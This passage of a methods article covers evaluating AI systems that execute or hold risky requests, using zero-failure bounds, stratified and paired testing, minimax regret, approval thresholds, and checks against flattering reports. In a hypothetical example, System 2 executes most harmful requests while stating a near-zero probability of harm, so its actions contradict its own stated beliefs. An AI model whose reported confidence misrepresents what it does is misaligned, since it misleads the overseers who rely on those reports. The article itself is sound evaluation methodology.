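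Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a *prior* (a distribution over the possible rates) that uses everything already known. Priors meant to be neutral can lead to opposite decisions. After 15 harmless requests, the equal-likelihood prior gives an estimate of 0.059, so the assistant should hold. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.031, so the assistant should execute.

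*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds gives a more pessimistic result than intended. If 300 trials show none of four kinds of failure, adding the four bounds gives 4 percent, although the same trials support a bound of 1 percent on all four together. Comparisons can also mislead if the evaluator uses the bound only for systems with no failures. A system with one failure in 300 trials has an observed rate of 0.33 percent, so it would look safer than a system with no failures and a bound of 1 percent.

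### Choosing and counting test cases

*Stratified sampling* ensures that the test includes enough dangerous cases. The evaluator divides requests into groups, or *strata*, and tests a chosen number from each. In the example, testing 60 requests from each of the five groups still takes 300 in total, but 60 come from group E instead of about three.

The results then need *reweighting*. The evaluator multiplies each group's average cost by the group's number of requests in ordinary use (here 700, 150, 100, 40 and 10) and adds the products. Without this step, Systems 1 and 2 would both have an agreement score of 60 percent instead of 75 and 95 percent.

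The true probabilities for real requests are unknown, so the strata have to depend on something visible beforehand, such as the tools a request uses or an independent risk score. The tested system's own probability is a poor choice, since System 2 gives groups A, D and E the same probability. Large weights are also risky. Each tested request from group A represents about 12 in ordinary use, so if the system executes a single harmful one, the estimated total rises by about 222.

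A *paired comparison* runs both systems on the same requests and subtracts their costs request by request. Where they take the same action, the difference is zero whatever the outcome, so nobody needs to label the request. Systems 1 and 2 both execute all of group A, which leaves 300 of every 1,000 requests for the experts. The true cost difference between the systems is 490 per 1,000 requests, and these designs estimate it with very different precision and effort:

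| Test design | Labels needed | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random 300 for each system | 600 | 238 |
| The same random 300 for both | about 90 | 224 |
| The same 300 for both, 60 from each group | 240 | 111 |
| The same random 1,000 for both | about 300 | 122 |

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the requests are independent. Test sets often contain many variants of a few source cases, and a system that fails on one variant is likely to fail on the others. The evaluator can allow for this with a *bootstrap* by source case. They draw source cases at random with replacement, keep all the variants of each, recalculate the result, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval.

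The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health test came from only four vignettes. Treating the responses as independent gives an interval of 39 to 64 percent for the share of emergencies missed, while resampling the four vignettes gives 16 to 88 percent. Even the wider interval is unreliable with so few vignettes.

If each source case has *m* variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, then *n* items carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten variants of each of 30 requests and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 items are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If the variants always succeed or fail together, the 300 items are equivalent to only 30, and a test without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate near 10 percent, instead of the 1 percent that 300 independent items would give.

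### How much evidence approval needs

Deciding whether to approve a new system is also a choice between two actions whose errors cause unequal losses. Evaluators usually use a hypothesis test, approving the system only if its apparent advantage would rarely arise by chance. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises this method for treating the two error probabilities differently while ignoring the size of the loss from each error. Regret accounts for both probability and loss by multiplying the chance of choosing the worse option by the resulting loss.

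*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example of how error rates affect regret. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment, and either a third of a year or five years with a new one. A conventional test has a 5 percent chance of adopting the new treatment when it is worse and a 20 percent chance of rejecting it when it is better. The first error loses two thirds of a year and the second loses four years. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives regrets of 1/30 and 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates changes the regrets to 2/15 and 1/5, which cuts the maximum from 4/5 to 1/5.

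The owner of an AI system that could do lasting damage may have reason to be stricter about approving it. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) explains a method by Tetenov that multiplies the regret from wrongful approval by a weight *K*. The owner approves the new system if its estimated saving exceeds *T* standard errors. Because nobody knows how much better or worse the system really is, the method uses the maximum regret from each kind of error.

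Raising *T* lowers the maximum regret from wrongful approval and raises the maximum from wrongful rejection. The best *T* is the one at which *K* times the first equals the second. Opocher gives the test levels for the last two rows of this table, and the other figures follow from the same equation:

| Weight on wrongful approval (*K*) | Saving needed, in standard errors (*T*) | Equivalent one-sided test level | Maximum regret from wrongful approval | Maximum regret from wrongful rejection |
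|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 27% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 19 | 1.08 | 14% | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.001 | 1.27 |

Both regrets are measured in standard errors, before weighting, so a more precise test reduces them. With equal weights, any estimated saving is enough for approval. A conventional 5 percent test is right only for an owner who thinks wrongful approval is about 102 times as bad as wrongful rejection.

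*K* should cover only what the cost totals leave out, such as the difficulty of withdrawing a system that people depend on. The totals already count a missed harm as 19 times as costly as a needless delay, so setting *K* to 19 for that reason would count the ratio twice.

Suppose System 2 is already in use and the owner is considering a switch to System 1. If the estimated saving equals the true saving of 490, it is 2.2 standard errors above zero in the paired random test of 300 requests and 4.4 in the stratified test. An owner with a *K* of 970 could approve System 1 only after the stratified test.

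Minimax regret can favor the option with the lower observed success rate. For results that are either successes or failures, Opocher describes an exact rule by Stoye that weights both errors equally and compares successes minus failures for the two options. Suppose a new system succeeds in 37 of 40 trials (92.5 percent) and the current one in 48 of 60 (80 percent). The new system has 34 more successes than failures and the current one has 36 more, so the current system is kept under this rule. A standard one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.04 and would lead to approving the new one.

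*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) found disagreements of this kind in real data on whether to provide people with information. In 18 subgroups, minimax regret withheld the information although a conventional test at the 5 or 10 percent level would have provided it. Many of these subgroups had unequal numbers in the two arms of the experiment. In most disagreements, however, the conventional test was more cautious than minimax regret. The minimax-regret rule minimises the maximum regret calculated before anyone sees the data, so its decisions can be hard to defend afterwards. Giving both systems the same number of trials removes the imbalance, and Stoye's rule then picks the one with more successes.

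The owner can also postpone the decision and test further. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, calculate an *A-value*, the highest cost at which another study is worthwhile under minimax regret. Calculating it requires only the first study's estimate and standard error, plus an assumption about the precision of the next study. Weaker evidence raises the A-value. For a given p-value, a more precise first study lowers it, because the effects still in doubt are smaller.

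They applied the method to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each programme would cost 10 million dollars to roll out. The median A-value was about 3,500 dollars and the mean was 310,000 dollars. If a follow-up study cost 500,000 dollars, only three programmes would justify one. The calculation leaves out what people lose while they wait for the results. For example, an owner who keeps using System 2 during further tests loses 490 for every 1,000 requests that System 1 could have handled.

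### A report on Systems 1 and 2

A useful report begins with the error costs, who chose them and when. Suppose that before the test the owner declared the usual costs of 19 and 1, and the same range of thresholds as in the sweep, 0.02 to 0.10. Both systems then took the stratified test of 300 requests. These are the results, reweighted to 1,000 requests in ordinary use, if every estimate equals its expected value:

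| Measure | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests executed | 9.5 of 45 (21%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| Harmless requests held | 164.5 of 955 (17%) | 94 of 955 (10%) |
| Regret at the declared costs (95% interval) | 50 (−141 to 241) | 540 (438 to 642) |
| Regret at thresholds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 | 0, 50, 0 | 570, 540, 490 |
| Group D and E requests executed in the test | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
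| Regret where the true margin is below 0.02 | 50 | 0 |
| Regret where the true margin is 0.02 to 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret where the true margin is above 0.1 | 0 | 540 |
| Agreement with the reference policy | 75% | 95% |

The fourth row gives three points from the full curve, which the report should plot. Each point comes from applying one threshold to the systems' probabilities, with the two error costs always adding up to 20. The intervals come from yes-or-no labels, so an estimate can be negative even though true regret can't. System 1's interval is also rough, because it is based on about six harmful requests in groups B and C. The paired difference between the systems is clearer: 490, with an interval of 273 to 707.

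The report should also list each grave error separately, with the request, the system's stated probability, its action and the likely consequence. For System 2, the list would show a stated probability of 0.005 next to every error, which suggests a single blind spot. System 1 has no such errors, but it had only 60 trials in each of groups D and E, so the upper bound on its failure rate is still near 5 percent in each group. The report should give agreement last because it ranks the systems in the wrong order.

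Current medical guidance recommends a similar mix of measures. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It treats four items as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with its decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event.

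System 2's calibration plot shows no wrong decision, but the last of these plots would reveal the problem by showing 33 of the 45 harmful requests at the lowest probability the system gives. System 2's AUC of 0.51, against 0.90 for System 1, would also be a warning. However, the guidance is about models that report probabilities, so it doesn't cover a system whose actions are inconsistent with its stated beliefs.

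Van Calster and colleagues advise against *improper* measures, for which wrong probabilities can have a better expected score than the right ones. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women. Recalibrating ADNEX improved its probabilities, but accuracy and most other summary measures of classification at the 10 percent threshold got noticeably worse. The original model had underestimated the risk, so the recalibrated model caught more cancers but raised more false alarms, and accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

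They recommend confidence intervals for every measure except clinical usefulness, where researchers disagree about them. An interval for regret is still worth reporting, because the owner has to judge whether further testing is worthwhile. They also cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. At a harm rate of 4.5 percent, a random sample would need about 2,200 requests to include 100 harmful ones.

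### Checks for a flattering report

A reader can check whether the evaluator chose the threshold on the test data. ADNEX's usual threshold of 10 percent implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as needless advanced surgery. At that threshold, the model missed 20 cancers and flagged 164 benign tumours. Counting each needless surgery as 1, the average loss was (9 × 20 + 164) / 894, or 0.38 per patient. On the same data, a threshold of 6 percent gives the lowest average loss, 0.35. Reporting only the 0.35 would credit the model with a correction that doctors didn't have when they used it. A reader should therefore ask for the result at the threshold implied by the relative harm of the two errors, or at one chosen on separate data.

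Another question is whether the researchers set the costs before seeing the results, because a low enough cost for a missed harm gives System 2's recorded actions a lower total cost than System 1's. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to publish their protocols in advance, and to share their code and data where they reasonably can, to prevent what they call performance hacking. Researchers can also follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. Readers can judge a study's quality and risk of bias with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025).

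A reader should also ask how many versions the developers tested. If ten versions are equally good and their estimated costs have independent errors with a standard error of 100, the lowest estimate will be about 154 too low on average. Testing the chosen version again on new requests removes this bias.

The number of source cases and the mix of requests also need checking. For example, leaving out group E lowers System 2's regret from 540 to 360 and raises its agreement score to 96 percent. Van Calster and colleagues similarly warn against comparing models on results from different datasets, because a difference in the cases can look like a difference between the models. The cases a system decided and those it deferred should add up to the whole test set, and the total cost should include the reviewers' time and errors.
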